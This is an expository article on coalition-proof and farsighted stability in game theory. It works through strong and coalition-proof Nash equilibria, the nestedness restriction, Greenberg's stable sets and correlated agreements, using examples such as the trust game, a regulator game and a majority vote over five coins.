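# Which group deviations are credible? Coalition-proof and farsighted stability in sequential games

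## Joint deviations, unenforceable agreements and games played in turn

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. The participants, called players, can be people, firms or governments. A coalition is any nonempty group of players, including a single player, and a joint deviation is a change of strategy or action that the members of a coalition make together. For example, two members of a three-firm cartel make a joint deviation when they agree to undercut the third, as do a buyer and a seller who keep trading a product after a regulator has banned it.

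When no court or contract enforces a coalition's agreement to deviate together, it is hard to say whether the other players should expect its members to carry it out. A joint deviation that would benefit every member can fail because one of them does better by breaking the agreement partway through, or because players outside the coalition respond to it. Since 1959 game theorists have proposed a series of tests for whether a joint deviation is credible, meaning that it survives whatever later responses the test allows. The tests give different results, even on games with two players and three possible endings.

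### Talk without contracts

In the early 1950s, the mathematician John Nash distinguished between cooperative and noncooperative games. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, explains that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in a cooperative game but not in a noncooperative one. Despite the name, players in a noncooperative game may talk, like one another and want many of the same things. But they have no way to commit themselves in advance, so each remains free to do what suits them when the time comes.

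Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, studied players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement between such players will hold only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties want to keep it even though nobody can make them.

Nash also proposed a way to study negotiation without assuming contracts: write each step of the bargaining into the game as a further move, then solve the larger game. Eric van Damme, a speaker at the Nobel seminar, pointed out that such a model has to resemble the real negotiation and still be simple enough to solve. Much of the work on coalitions instead leaves the talk out of the model and examines whether some coalition could plan a deviation from a given agreement. In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, for example, Moreno and Wooders (1996) let the players talk in a first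 stage, where they reach an agreement and may also plan deviations from it, but allow no more communication in the second stage, when the players act. This is a real restriction in a game with several moves in a row, where a buyer and a seller might well talk again after learning that a ban is in force.

### Nash equilibrium and the coalitions that upset it

A strategy is a complete plan of action for one player, and a strategy profile is one such plan for every player. The profile determines the outcome of the game and each player's payoff, a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by switching strategies while all the others keep theirs. In symbols, the profile s is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy rᵢ available to i, where uᵢ is player i's payoff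 and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies in s.

Van Damme explains Nash's reasoning by supposing that a theory predicts one strategy profile for rational players, and that the players know the theory. If one player would do better by deviating while the others follow the prediction, the prediction defeats itself. An agreement also defeats itself if a party wants to break it as soon as everyone has made it. But Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time, and players who can talk may deviate together.

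Moreno and Wooders use a three-player version of matching pennies to show how two players can gain by deviating together from a Nash equilibrium. The players show heads or tails at the same time. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. Suppose players 1 and 2 plan to show heads and player 3 plans to show tails. This is a Nash equilibrium because the coins still won't match if player 1 or player 2 switches alone, and player 3 is already winning. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to tails, all three coins match and each of the two wins a penny. Neither has a reason to back out, since a penny is the most they can get in this game.

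Other joint gains are less credible. In the Prisoners' Dilemma with Moreno and Wooders' payoffs, both players get 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate, while a player who defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players would gain by moving to cooperation together, but each could then raise their own payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting alone. Neither could expect the other to stick to the plan, so it would be odd to say that the plan makes mutual defection unstable.

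Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium (1959), the oldest formal test for coalitions, treats the two examples alike. It is a profile from which no coalition can move to the benefit of all its members, whether or not the move would last, and neither game has one if players choose their strategies independently. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that a self-enforcing agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, because a single player is the smallest coalition, but that being one is not sufficient. Their coalition-proof Nash equilibrium has to withstand only the joint deviations that no smaller group inside the coalition would undo.

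### Game trees and backward induction

When players move in turn, a coalition member who moves later can see the earlier moves before deciding whether to keep the bargain. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) sets out the standard model. A game tree starts at one decision point and branches once for each action available at each point, until every path ends with a payoff for each player. Perfect information means that whoever moves knows all the earlier moves.

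A strategy in such a game specifies an action at each of the player's decision points, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne concedes that this goes beyond the everyday meaning of "plan". The extra detail matters for coalitions because a deviation takes play to points that the original strategies would never have reached, and whether the coalition gains depends on what the players would do there.

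Osborne's entry game shows why Nash equilibrium is too weak for games played in turn. A challenger either stays out of a market, which gives it 1 and the incumbent firm 2, or enters. If it enters, the incumbent either acquiesces, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fights, which gives both 0. In one of the two Nash equilibria, the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the other, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning this because it never has to act on it. But the threat is not credible, because once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing.

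Reinhard Selten's 1965 remedy was to require that a strategy profile be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that starts at one decision point and contains everything that can follow it. Such a profile is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the entry game, only the profile with entry and acquiescence qualifies. Selten's reason, in van Damme's summary, was that if a profile is not a Nash equilibrium in some subgame, at least one player would want to abandon the plan once play got there.

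Backward induction finds these equilibria. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write it as a short algorithm. The algorithm takes a decision point where every available action ends the game, chooses an action that gives the player moving there the highest payoff, and replaces the decision point with the resulting payoffs. It repeats this until only the start of the tree is left. When several actions tie for the highest payoff, different runs can choose different ones, and Apt and Simon prove that all the runs together produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. It follows that every finite game with perfect information has at least one.

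Tied payoffs can leave more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. If fighting brought the incumbent in the entry game 1 instead of 0, both Nash equilibria would be subgame-perfect, and backward induction would not determine whether the challenger should enter.

Backward induction also gives results that many people find hard to accept. Apt and Simon work through a six-move version of the centipede game, in which two players alternately stop or continue. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player stops at once, for payoffs of (1,0), although both players would be far better off continuing to the end, at (6,5). Continuing is an obvious joint deviation, but backward induction rules it out because the last mover would get 6 instead of 5 by stopping.

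### The trust game and the regulator game

Two small games show most of the disagreements between the tests. In the trust game, player 1 chooses between Not, which ends the game at (1,1), and Trust. After Trust, player 2 chooses between Return, with payoffs (2,2), and Keep, with payoffs (0,3). EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics, describes a laboratory version with the same structure. Both players start with $5, and player 1 can end the game there. If player 1 instead passes the $5 on, the experimenter triples it, and player 2 either shares, leaving player 1 with $7.50 and player 2 with $12.50, or keeps all $20.

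Player 2 gets 3 from Keep and 2 from Return, so would choose Keep. Player 1 would therefore get 0 from Trust and 1 from Not, and chooses Not, so the backward induction solution is (1,1). Both players would prefer (2,2) and can tell each other so beforehand, but by the time player 2 has to act, player 1 has already moved and cannot respond if player 2 chooses Keep. Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics and Coalitions in Sequential Games*, analyse a game with the same order of preferences. They find that stopping at once is the only Nash equilibrium, and that it is not a strong Nash equilibrium because both players would gain by deviating from it together.

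The regulator game has three players. A regulator bans or allows a product, a buyer then decides whether to buy it, and if the buyer buys, a seller sets a high or low price. The buyer can buy the product even if it is banned.

| Course of play | Regulator | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, Not | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ban, Buy, High | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ban, Buy, Low | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Allow, Not | 4 | 2 | 1 |
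| Allow, Buy, High | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Allow, Buy, Low | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The preference orders follow a three-player example by Mehmet Ismail, with the roles renamed. We again solve the game backward from the last move. If the buyer purchases after Ban, the seller sets a high price, which gives the seller 4 rather than 2. If the buyer purchases after Allow, the seller sets a low price and gets 3 rather than 1. The buyer therefore doesn't buy after Ban, because buying at the high price gives the buyer 1 and not buying gives 2. After Allow, the buyer buys and gets 4. The regulator chooses Ban because it gets 3 from Ban and 2 from Allow. The outcome is Ban-Not, with payoffs (3,2,1). No player faces a tie, so this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

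The game has another Nash equilibrium. Suppose the buyer plans to buy whatever the regulator does, and the seller plans to charge the low price in either case. The regulator then does best to allow the product, getting 2 rather than the 1 it would get from a ban, and neither the buyer nor the seller can gain by changing strategy alone. Play ends at Allow-Buy-Low, with payoffs (2,4,3). This profile is not subgame perfect because the seller plans to charge the low price under a ban but would abandon that plan if the occasion arose.

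Yet the buyer and the seller have a motive to make that plan together, because after Ban both prefer Buy-Low to Not. The buyer would get 3 instead of 2, and the seller 2 instead of 1. No other coalition deviation from the solution makes every member better off. The regulator would gain only at Allow-Not, which gives the buyer and the seller the same payoffs as the solution. But once the buyer has bought, the seller prefers High to Low. The subgame after Ban is the trust game again, with the buyer as player 1 and the seller as player 2.

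If the buyer and the seller can be relied on to trade at the low price, a ban leaves the regulator with 1, so it is sensible to allow the product. Ismail (2018), in *The story of conflict and cooperation*, argues that the usual analysis is wrong to dismiss this possibility. He points out that a regulator who counts on Ban-Not needs some assurance that the other two will act separately, and that somebody would have to enforce this too, although people commonly suppose that only cooperation needs an enforcer. His own solution lets the buyer and the seller act as one player. This is a good objection to the assumption that they will not coordinate, but it does not explain what keeps the seller to the low price after the purchase, and without a contract the regulator's best choice depends on that.

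### Three questions to put to any test

Whether a deviation stands depends on who may respond to it. When players 1 and 2 in the pennies game switch to tails together, neither wants to switch back, so the deviation stands if only its own members may reconsider. But player 3 now loses two pennies and would win two by switching to heads. If outsiders may also respond, player 3's switch wipes out the gain to players 1 and 2, who then have reason to switch again.

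A deviation's appeal can depend on whether the deviators consider only the next step or the final outcome. In the trust game, player 1 expects 2 from Trust when looking only at the promised result, but 0 when anticipating what player 2 will really do. Foresight can also encourage a deviation. A challenger who faces a plan to fight seems to fall from 1 to 0 by entering the market, but the incumbent will then prefer to acquiesce, and the challenger ends with 2. Concepts of farsighted stability, such as Michael Chwe's largest consistent set (1994), start from this kind of reasoning.

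*Must the responders choose their best option?* In the regulator game, the low price gives the seller 2, up from 1 at Ban-Not. If a response only has to leave the responder better off than before the deviation, the seller can promise the low price, and the plan to trade under the ban looks credible. If the seller must instead choose the best price available at that point, which is High, the buyer foresees a payoff of 1 and the sale does not happen.

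## Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium: deviations tested from inside the group

Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium is a weaker form of Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, specifies that the players outside the coalition keep their strategies fixed. Formally, a strategy profile s is a strong Nash equilibrium if, for every coalition S and every profile t that differs from s only in the strategies of S's members, uᵢ(t) ≤ uᵢ(s) for at least one member i of S. This is Nash's condition when S is a single player, and it means that no other profile is better for everyone when S contains all players.

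Aumann intended the concept for infinitely repeated games in which each player's payoff is the average over all rounds. Players outside the deviating group can punish a deviation in such a game without changing their strategies, because a strategy for the repeated game already specifies how to respond in later rounds. In a game played once with simultaneous moves, outsiders who keep their strategies cannot respond to the deviation.

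An example of Aumann's shows how demanding strong Nash equilibrium is in a single play. Player 1 either goes right, which ends the game at (2,1), or goes left, after which player 2 chooses between (6,0) and (0,6). Player 2 would choose (0,6), so player 1 goes right. But the two could agree that player 1 goes left and player 2 then tosses a fair coin to choose, for an average of (3,3). Both would gain, so going right is not a strong Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of this game gives (2,1), so the game has no strong one. Yet in a single play, player 2 has no reason to toss the coin once player 1 has gone left. Repeating the game might hold player 2 to the agreement, because player 1 could respond to a breach by going right in later rounds.

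Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, concludes that strong Nash equilibrium tacitly assumes that a deviating coalition can make a binding agreement. He adds that if binding agreements are available, there is no reason to consider only Nash equilibria. He is right, because the players could bind themselves to the coin toss from the start. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, raise the same objection to the repeated version, in which deviators can commit to long-term plans that are not credible.

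A modest fix is to count a joint deviation only if no single member would then want to abandon it. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses such a condition, "semi-strong" Nash equilibrium, which Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz introduced. It requires the deviators' new strategies to form a Nash equilibrium among themselves while the outsiders' strategies stay fixed. This rules out the coin toss and mutual cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma as credible deviations. But the condition doesn't account for coalitions of three or more, in which two members may together abandon a plan that neither would abandon alone.

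### The definition, by number of players

Bernheim and colleagues close the gap by applying one test to the whole set of players, to any coalition that deviates, and to every smaller group inside that coalition. The definition uses the smaller game left to a coalition J when everyone outside J is held to their strategies in a profile s. The players in this game are the members of J. They have all their original strategies, and their payoffs are those of the full game given the outsiders' fixed strategies.

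In the form that *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) gives it, the definition runs as follows.

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is a CPNE if it gives that player the highest payoff available.
2. Now take a game with n players, where n is at least two, and suppose that the definition is already in place for all games with fewer. A profile s is self-enforcing if, for every coalition J smaller than the full set of players, J's part of s is a CPNE of the game left to J.
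3. A self-enforcing profile s is a CPNE if no other self-enforcing profile gives every player a strictly higher payoff.

With three players, a profile must pass six checks to be self-enforcing, one for each player and one for each pair. The check on a pair is itself a two-player problem, so the third clause applies there too. The pair's part of the profile must not be worse for both than some other plan that the two could keep to. The final comparison includes only self-enforcing profiles, because the players cannot agree to switch to a profile that some group would abandon, even if it is better for everybody.

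Moreno and Wooders define the same equilibria by starting from deviations. They count every deviation by a single player as self-enforcing. A larger coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group's members. A CPNE is a profile from which no coalition, including the coalition of all players, has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off. A credible deviation under CPNE therefore has to survive only further deviations by smaller groups within the deviating coalition, and only those that are themselves self-enforcing.

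Every strong Nash equilibrium is a CPNE, which can be proved by induction on the number of players. With one player, both conditions require the highest available payoff. Suppose the result holds for all games with fewer than n players, and let s be a strong Nash equilibrium of an n-player game. Any deviation that some members of a smaller coalition J could make in the game left to J is also open to them in the full game, so it cannot benefit all of them. J's part of s is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium of the game left to J, and hence a CPNE of it. Since this is true of every J, s is self-enforcing. No profile, self-enforcing or not, gives every player more than s does, because otherwise the coalition of all players would move to it.

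A coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (CPNE) need not be a strong Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, both players would gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, so mutual defection is not strong. It is still a CPNE, because each player would then gain by defecting again. More profiles survive under CPNE because it rules out deviations that are not self-enforcing, but some games, such as the three-player pennies game, have no CPNE.

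### Two players, and the trust game

With two players, the only smaller coalitions are individual players. The second clause then requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's, so the self-enforcing profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. The third clause removes any Nash equilibrium that is strictly worse for both players than another, and the remaining equilibria are the CPNE.

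In a two-player game, coalition-proofness removes an equilibrium only if another equilibrium is strictly better for both players. *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue 1999) gives an example with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (2,2) and (1,2). Both are CPNEs, because player 2 gains nothing by moving from the second to the first. Both equilibria of the entry game are also CPNEs, because the challenger does better in one and the incumbent in the other. One of them rests on the incumbent's empty threat to fight, and it is ruled out only if the test is applied again in every subgame.

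The trust game looks like this when each player picks a strategy in advance:

| | Player 2: Return | Player 2: Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Not | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: Trust | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

(Not, Keep) is the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in the table. In the other equilibria, player 1 still chooses Not and player 2 plans to return the money with some probability, up to one half, so the payoffs are also (1,1). No equilibrium is better for both players, so (1,1) is the coalition-proof outcome.

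Both players would still gain by moving together to Trust and Return. But with player 1 held to Trust, player 2 faces a one-player game in which Return is not the best choice. The joint move is therefore not self-enforcing and cannot rule out (1,1). Under strong Nash equilibrium it does rule out (1,1), because what player 2 would do next does not matter.

Holding player 1 to Trust is quite realistic in this game because player 1 moves first. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a player who considers defecting has to assume that the partner will keep the bargain, which is less realistic because the partner chooses at the same time and has the same temptation.

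### When outsiders could respond

Under CPNE, only members of the coalition that made a deviation can deviate from it further. Game theorists call this the nestedness restriction, because each group that deviates further is a subset of the previous one. Xue objects to this restriction with the following simultaneous-move game. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B.

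| | L and A | R and A | L and B | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |

If nobody randomises, the game has two Nash equilibria, (U,L,A) with payoffs (2,2,1) and (D,R,B) with payoffs (1,4,1). If player 3 is held to A, both (U,L) and (D,R) are Nash equilibria of the game between players 1 and 2, and (D,R) gives each of them 3 instead of 2. Neither would gain by leaving (D,R) alone, since player 1's payoff would fall to 1 and player 2's to 0. Their joint deviation from (U,L,A) is therefore self-enforcing, so (U,L,A) is not a CPNE.

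(D,R,B) is coalition-proof. If player 3 plays B, players 1 and 2 both do best at (D,R). If player 2 plays R, player 1 prefers D whatever player 3 does, and player 3 then prefers B. If player 1 plays D, player 2 prefers R whatever player 3 does, and player 3 again prefers B. No other profile makes all three players better off, because (D,R,B) already gives player 2 a payoff of 4, the highest player 2 can get in the game.

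The deviation that eliminates (U,L,A) would not last if player 3 heard of it. At (D,R,A) player 3 gets 0 and can raise this to 1 by switching to B. Play then ends at (D,R,B), where player 1 gets 1, half the payoff from (U,L,A). Xue concludes that player 1 would neither propose the joint deviation nor accept it. Under CPNE, player 3's switch does not count against the deviation, because player 3 was not in the deviating coalition.

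A member of the deviating group might also invite an outsider to join a second deviation. Ehud Kalai raised this possibility in a remark quoted by Joseph Greenberg (1989), and *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Chakravorti and Kahn, 1991) takes it as the starting point for its theory. In the paper's first example, an agreement gives three players payoffs of (0,0,10). Players 1 and 2 can deviate together to (1,1,−5), and neither would then want to undo this alone. But player 1 can then arrange a further switch with player 3 that leads to (2,−5,20). Player 2, who joined the first deviation to gain 1, ends up losing 5. The original agreement is not a CPNE, even though player 2 would have done better by keeping to it.

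Nestedness is well justified when the talk is private and everybody chooses at once. Suppose that players 1 and 2 in Xue's game make their plan in secret. Player 3 still expects them to play U and L, against which A gives player 3 a payoff of 1 and B gives 0, so player 3 chooses A. The deviators get 3 each, and player 3 learns of the deviation too late to respond. Xue describes the process behind CPNE as one in which a coalition that has reached an agreement leaves the negotiations, and its members never approach outsiders again.

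Secrecy also makes recruitment difficult. When player 1 approaches player 3 in Chakravorti and Kahn's example, player 3 cannot see what players 1 and 2 have agreed, and player 1 may be lying about it. Chakravorti and Kahn think that Bernheim and colleagues adopted nestedness because nobody had worked out what a recruit in this position should believe.

The restriction is also mathematically convenient. Judging a deviation by three players requires knowing what pairs would do, which in turn requires knowing what single players would do, and the recursion ends there. If outsiders could join in, a different pair or all three players might respond to a deviation by two. The number of players would then no longer fall at each step, and the recursion would never end.

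This last point makes the definition appealing but is hardly evidence that real coalitions behave this way. The argument from secrecy is better, but it depends on the setting. In Xue's own theory, negotiation is open. A coalition announces its new strategies to everyone and any other coalition may respond, so player 3 hears of the plan. Chakravorti and Kahn keep negotiation private but still allow recruitment in some cases. They let player 3 accept player 1's invitation if, whatever player 1's hidden bargain, the switch could benefit player 1 only when it would also benefit player 3. Player 3 can then infer from the invitation that switching is worthwhile, without seeing the earlier agreement. That condition holds in their example.

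Allowing more responses can make an agreement either more or less stable. A response that defeats a deviation protects the original agreement, but a further response that defeats the first one makes the deviation viable again. Chakravorti and Kahn's set of equilibria therefore neither contains the set of CPNEs nor is contained in it. The agreement with payoffs (0,0,10) passes their test but is not coalition-proof, and the reverse is true in another of their examples.

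Sequential games need separate treatment because an outsider can see a deviation without being told. Suppose player 3 moves last in Xue's game, after watching players 1 and 2, and plans to choose B after (D,R) and A after anything else. Holding player 3's strategy fixed now means holding this whole plan fixed, including the reply to (D,R). If players 1 and 2 jointly move to (D,R), player 3 chooses B and the payoffs are (1,4,1). Player 1 loses, so the two no longer have a deviation that benefits both. U and L followed by A is now a CPNE, and even a strong Nash equilibrium, because player 3 already gets their highest payoff in the game and no other change by players 1 and 2 helps either of them.

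In a sequential game, the nestedness restriction is less of a problem than Xue's table suggests, provided that the outsider moves after the deviation and sees it. An outsider who has already moved cannot respond anyway. In the regulator game, the buyer and seller trade under the ban after the regulator has made its only move, and their plan fails because the seller itself prefers the high price. Recruitment is still a problem, and the basic definition of CPNE does not guarantee that the outsider would want to carry out the planned reply.

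### Greenberg's version

Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, arrived at the same equilibria without any recursion on the number of players. He used the stable set, an idea that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed in 1944. The objects in his construction are pairs (S,x), where S is a coalition and x a strategy profile. One can think of S as the people still in the room and x as the plan in front of them. A pair (T,y) dominates (S,x) if three things are true:

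- T is S itself or a smaller group inside S;
- y differs from x only in the strategies of T's members;
- every member of T gets a strictly higher payoff at y than at x.

A set K of pairs is stable if no pair in K dominates another pair in K and every pair outside K is dominated by some pair in K. Greenberg proved that a profile x is a CPNE exactly when the pair (N,x) belongs to K, where N is the set of all players. Under the same dominance relation, the strong Nash equilibria are the profiles x for which no pair dominates (N,x).

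The trust game shows the difference. With both players in the room, the plan (Trust, Return) dominates (Not, Keep), so (Not, Keep) is not a strong Nash equilibrium. But once player 1 has settled on Trust, player 2, alone in the room, would replace Return with Keep and get 3, player 2's highest payoff in the game. Nothing dominates that pair, so it belongs to K, which puts (Trust, Return) outside K. Objections from outside K do not count, so (Not, Keep) stays in K. Greenberg suggests that the difference between the two concepts is whether players can make credible counter-threats.

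In Xue's three-player game, whether the profile (D,R,A) belongs to the stable set K depends on the coalition it is paired with. Paired with players 1 and 2, as a private arrangement between them, it belongs to K because they cannot do better against A, either together or alone. In this role it eliminates (U,L,A). Paired with all three players, as an agreement among them, (D,R,A) is outside K because player 3 would switch to B.

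Greenberg's version also shows why nestedness guarantees a unique stable set, K, when the game has finitely many profiles. In a chain of pairs where each dominates the one before, the coalition either shrinks or stays the same, and as long as it stays the same, all its members' payoffs rise. The chain therefore can't return to an earlier pair, and because there are finitely many pairs, it must end. A pair that nothing dominates belongs to K, any pair it dominates is outside K, and a pair whose dominators are all outside K belongs to K. Working back from the ends of the chains with these rules settles whether each pair is in K. A CPNE may still not exist, since K may contain no pair that includes all the players.

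If T no longer has to lie inside S, the label S is unnecessary, as Xue notes, and dominance becomes a relation between profiles. That relation can be cyclic, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma when each player can only cooperate or defect. A profile in which one player defects dominates mutual cooperation. Mutual defection dominates that profile, because the exploited player raises their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. And mutual cooperation dominates mutual defection.

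No set of profiles is stable here. A set that contains mutual defection cannot contain any other profile, so nothing in it dominates mutual cooperation. A set without mutual defection must contain mutual cooperation, and then nothing in it dominates the profiles with a single defector. Nestedness breaks this circle when one player defects alone. The other player is outside that one-member coalition and is not allowed to respond, so the defection stands and the plan to cooperate fails. Chakravorti and Kahn find similar circles among three players even with their restrictions on recruitment.

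Some political coalitions grow by taking in new members and do not split. Xue mentions a theory by Daniel Arce that reverses nestedness for such cases, so that only larger coalitions may revise what a smaller one has agreed. Cooperation then becomes possible in the Prisoners' Dilemma, because the two players never separate once they have formed a coalition. This result depends entirely on the assumption that a coalition cannot break up, which is hard to defend where members remain free to act alone.

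Nestedness also makes every CPNE a Nash equilibrium. A coalition with one member contains no smaller group, so nothing can undo a profitable deviation by a single player. If outsiders may respond, a stable agreement need not be a Nash equilibrium. Chakravorti and Kahn describe a two-player game with open objections in which each player would gain by leaving an agreement, but the other would then gain by switching too. The second switch defeats the first, so the agreement counts as stable. That conclusion is reasonable if everyone can see a departure and respond before play ends. If the players instead choose once, at the same time, after the talks end, each would leave. Xue drops nestedness but keeps this final simultaneous choice, and therefore accepts only Nash equilibria as final agreements.

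## When no coalition-proof agreement exists

In some games no agreement is coalition-proof, because some group can always find a better arrangement that its members will keep. The classic example is a majority vote on how to divide a fixed sum. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) use a five-coin version adapted from Bernheim and colleagues in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*.

### Five coins and three votes

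Three players vote at the same time, each for a ranking of all three. If at least two choose the same ranking, the player it puts first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything. The ranking 123 has player 1 first, player 2 second and player 3 last.

Suppose everyone agrees to vote 123, which gives payoffs (3,2,0). This is a Nash equilibrium, because 123 still has a majority if one player changes their vote. But players 2 and 3 can both switch to 231, which raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 and player 3's from 0 to 2. Player 2 then has the highest payoff anyone can get, and player 3 would get 0 by breaking away, since the only other vote to join is player 1's vote for 123. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so the agreement on 123 is not a CPNE.

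An agreement on 231 fails in the same way when players 3 and 1 switch to 312, and an agreement on 312 fails when players 1 and 2 switch to 123. The players can't settle on three different votes either, because every ranking gives coins to two players, so at least one player would gain by joining someone else's vote. So in every Nash equilibrium without randomisation, the player with two coins and the player with none can form a new majority. Player 1 might like to win player 3 back by offering first place, but under CPNE an outsider can't respond.

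### Agreements that rest on a shared draw

CPNE allows players to randomise only independently. Players who can talk might instead let a common random draw decide what each of them does. Such a plan is called a correlated strategy, which is a probability distribution over complete action profiles. Moreno and Wooders picture a mediator who draws a profile and privately tells each player their recommended action. The strategy is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying.

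The three-player pennies game has no CPNE, but it has a coalition-proof agreement if players can use a shared draw. When all three players toss separate fair coins, players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average, and they could raise their average to zero by both showing heads. Suppose instead that they share one coin, so that both show heads or both show tails, while player 3 tosses another. Everyone then averages zero. Player 1 or 2 would certainly lose a penny by deviating alone, and together they cannot match player 3 more than half the time. Player 3 gains nothing by switching between heads and tails, and no coalition with player 3 can benefit all its members because player 3's interests are directly opposed to the others'.

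An agreement can also fail when players can correlate their actions. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms that decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2, for an average payoff of −1/2. This is a CPNE, because each of the other two Nash equilibria leaves one firm with −1. But if the firms tossed a coin to decide who enters, each would average 0. Neither would deviate from the result, since the firm that stays out loses 1 and would lose 2 by entering. Even without a coin, the firms can improve their average payoff to −5/16 by announcing their intentions at random and following the announcements whenever exactly one firm says it will enter.

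So correlation lets players make more agreements, but it also lets coalitions plan more deviations. Because the first effect creates a stable agreement in the pennies game and the second destroys one in the market game, neither set of equilibria contains the other.

Moreno and Wooders define a deviation as a plan that tells a coalition S what to do for every combination of recommendations its members might receive. They imagine the members handing their unopened envelopes to a new mediator, who reads the recommendations b_S and draws new actions a_S with probability η_S(a_S | b_S). If the original agreement is μ and the outsiders obey it, the new distribution is

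μ′(a_S, a₋S) = Σ μ(b_S, a₋S) · η_S(a_S | b_S),

where the sum runs over all b_S. The rest of the test is the same as for CPNE. A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium is a correlated strategy from which no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off.

Moreno and Wooders assume that a coalition plans before any player sees a recommendation, and this timing affects which agreements are stable. They compare two correlated equilibria in the game of Chicken, one giving each player 5 on average and the other 5.25. Players who talk beforehand would choose the second. Under Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg's rival definition, coalitions plan only after the recommendations arrive, and the first is also stable because a player whose recommendation leads to 7, the best payoff in the game, then has no reason to renegotiate.

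### A condition that guarantees an agreement

An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a random mix of actions, gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Iterated elimination deletes all such actions, then any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until none remain. Moreno and Wooders prove that a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium exists if one correlated strategy on the surviving actions weakly Pareto-dominates every other, meaning that it gives every player at least as high a payoff.

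Suppose a coalition of two or more deviates from an agreement on surviving actions, and its plan uses some actions that the elimination deletes. In the round that deletes the first of these, everything the other players do under the plan is still available, so the member assigned the deleted action would gain by replacing it and would abandon the plan alone. A group's deviation can therefore be self-enforcing only if it stays within the surviving actions, where by assumption nothing is better for anyone than the agreement.

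The Prisoners' Dilemma meets the condition because only mutual defection survives the elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Few games with a real conflict of interest meet it. The five-coin game fails because elimination deletes nothing, since a player's vote makes no difference when the other two agree, and the players disagree about which ranking is best. The trust game also fails. Player 2's plan makes no difference if player 1 chooses Not, so Return is not strictly dominated. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the trust game still has a coalition-proof outcome at (1,1).

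With three players, allowing correlated strategies does not guarantee that a coalition-proof agreement exists. Moreno and Wooders take an example from Einy and Peleg in which each player in effect names a partner, and two players who name each other split five units 3 to 2. In any correlated equilibrium, the player with the lowest average payoff gets at most 5/3. That player can team up with the partner who would take 3 and leave them 2. Both gain, and neither wants to back out.

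### Why weaker equilibria fail too

Liu and colleagues extend the negative result to a larger class, the coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). In a CCE, each player must decide whether to follow their recommendation before seeing it, and the only alternative is to commit to a fixed action. A distribution π over action profiles is a CCE if E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action a′ᵢ, where E is the average over profiles a drawn from π. All Nash and correlated equilibria satisfy this weaker condition.

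We can number the players in any CCE of the five-coin game so that player 1 has the highest average payoff and player 3 the lowest. The averages add up to at most 5, so player 2 has at most 2.5 and player 3 at most 5/3. Players 2 and 3 can therefore both gain by voting 231, which guarantees them 3 and 2 respectively. Player 2 has no reason to leave this deal. Liu and colleagues argue that player 3 has none either, because player 3 could then win coins only by matching player 1's vote. If that averaged more than 2, player 3 could have gained by doing it in the original equilibrium, which would then not have been a CCE.

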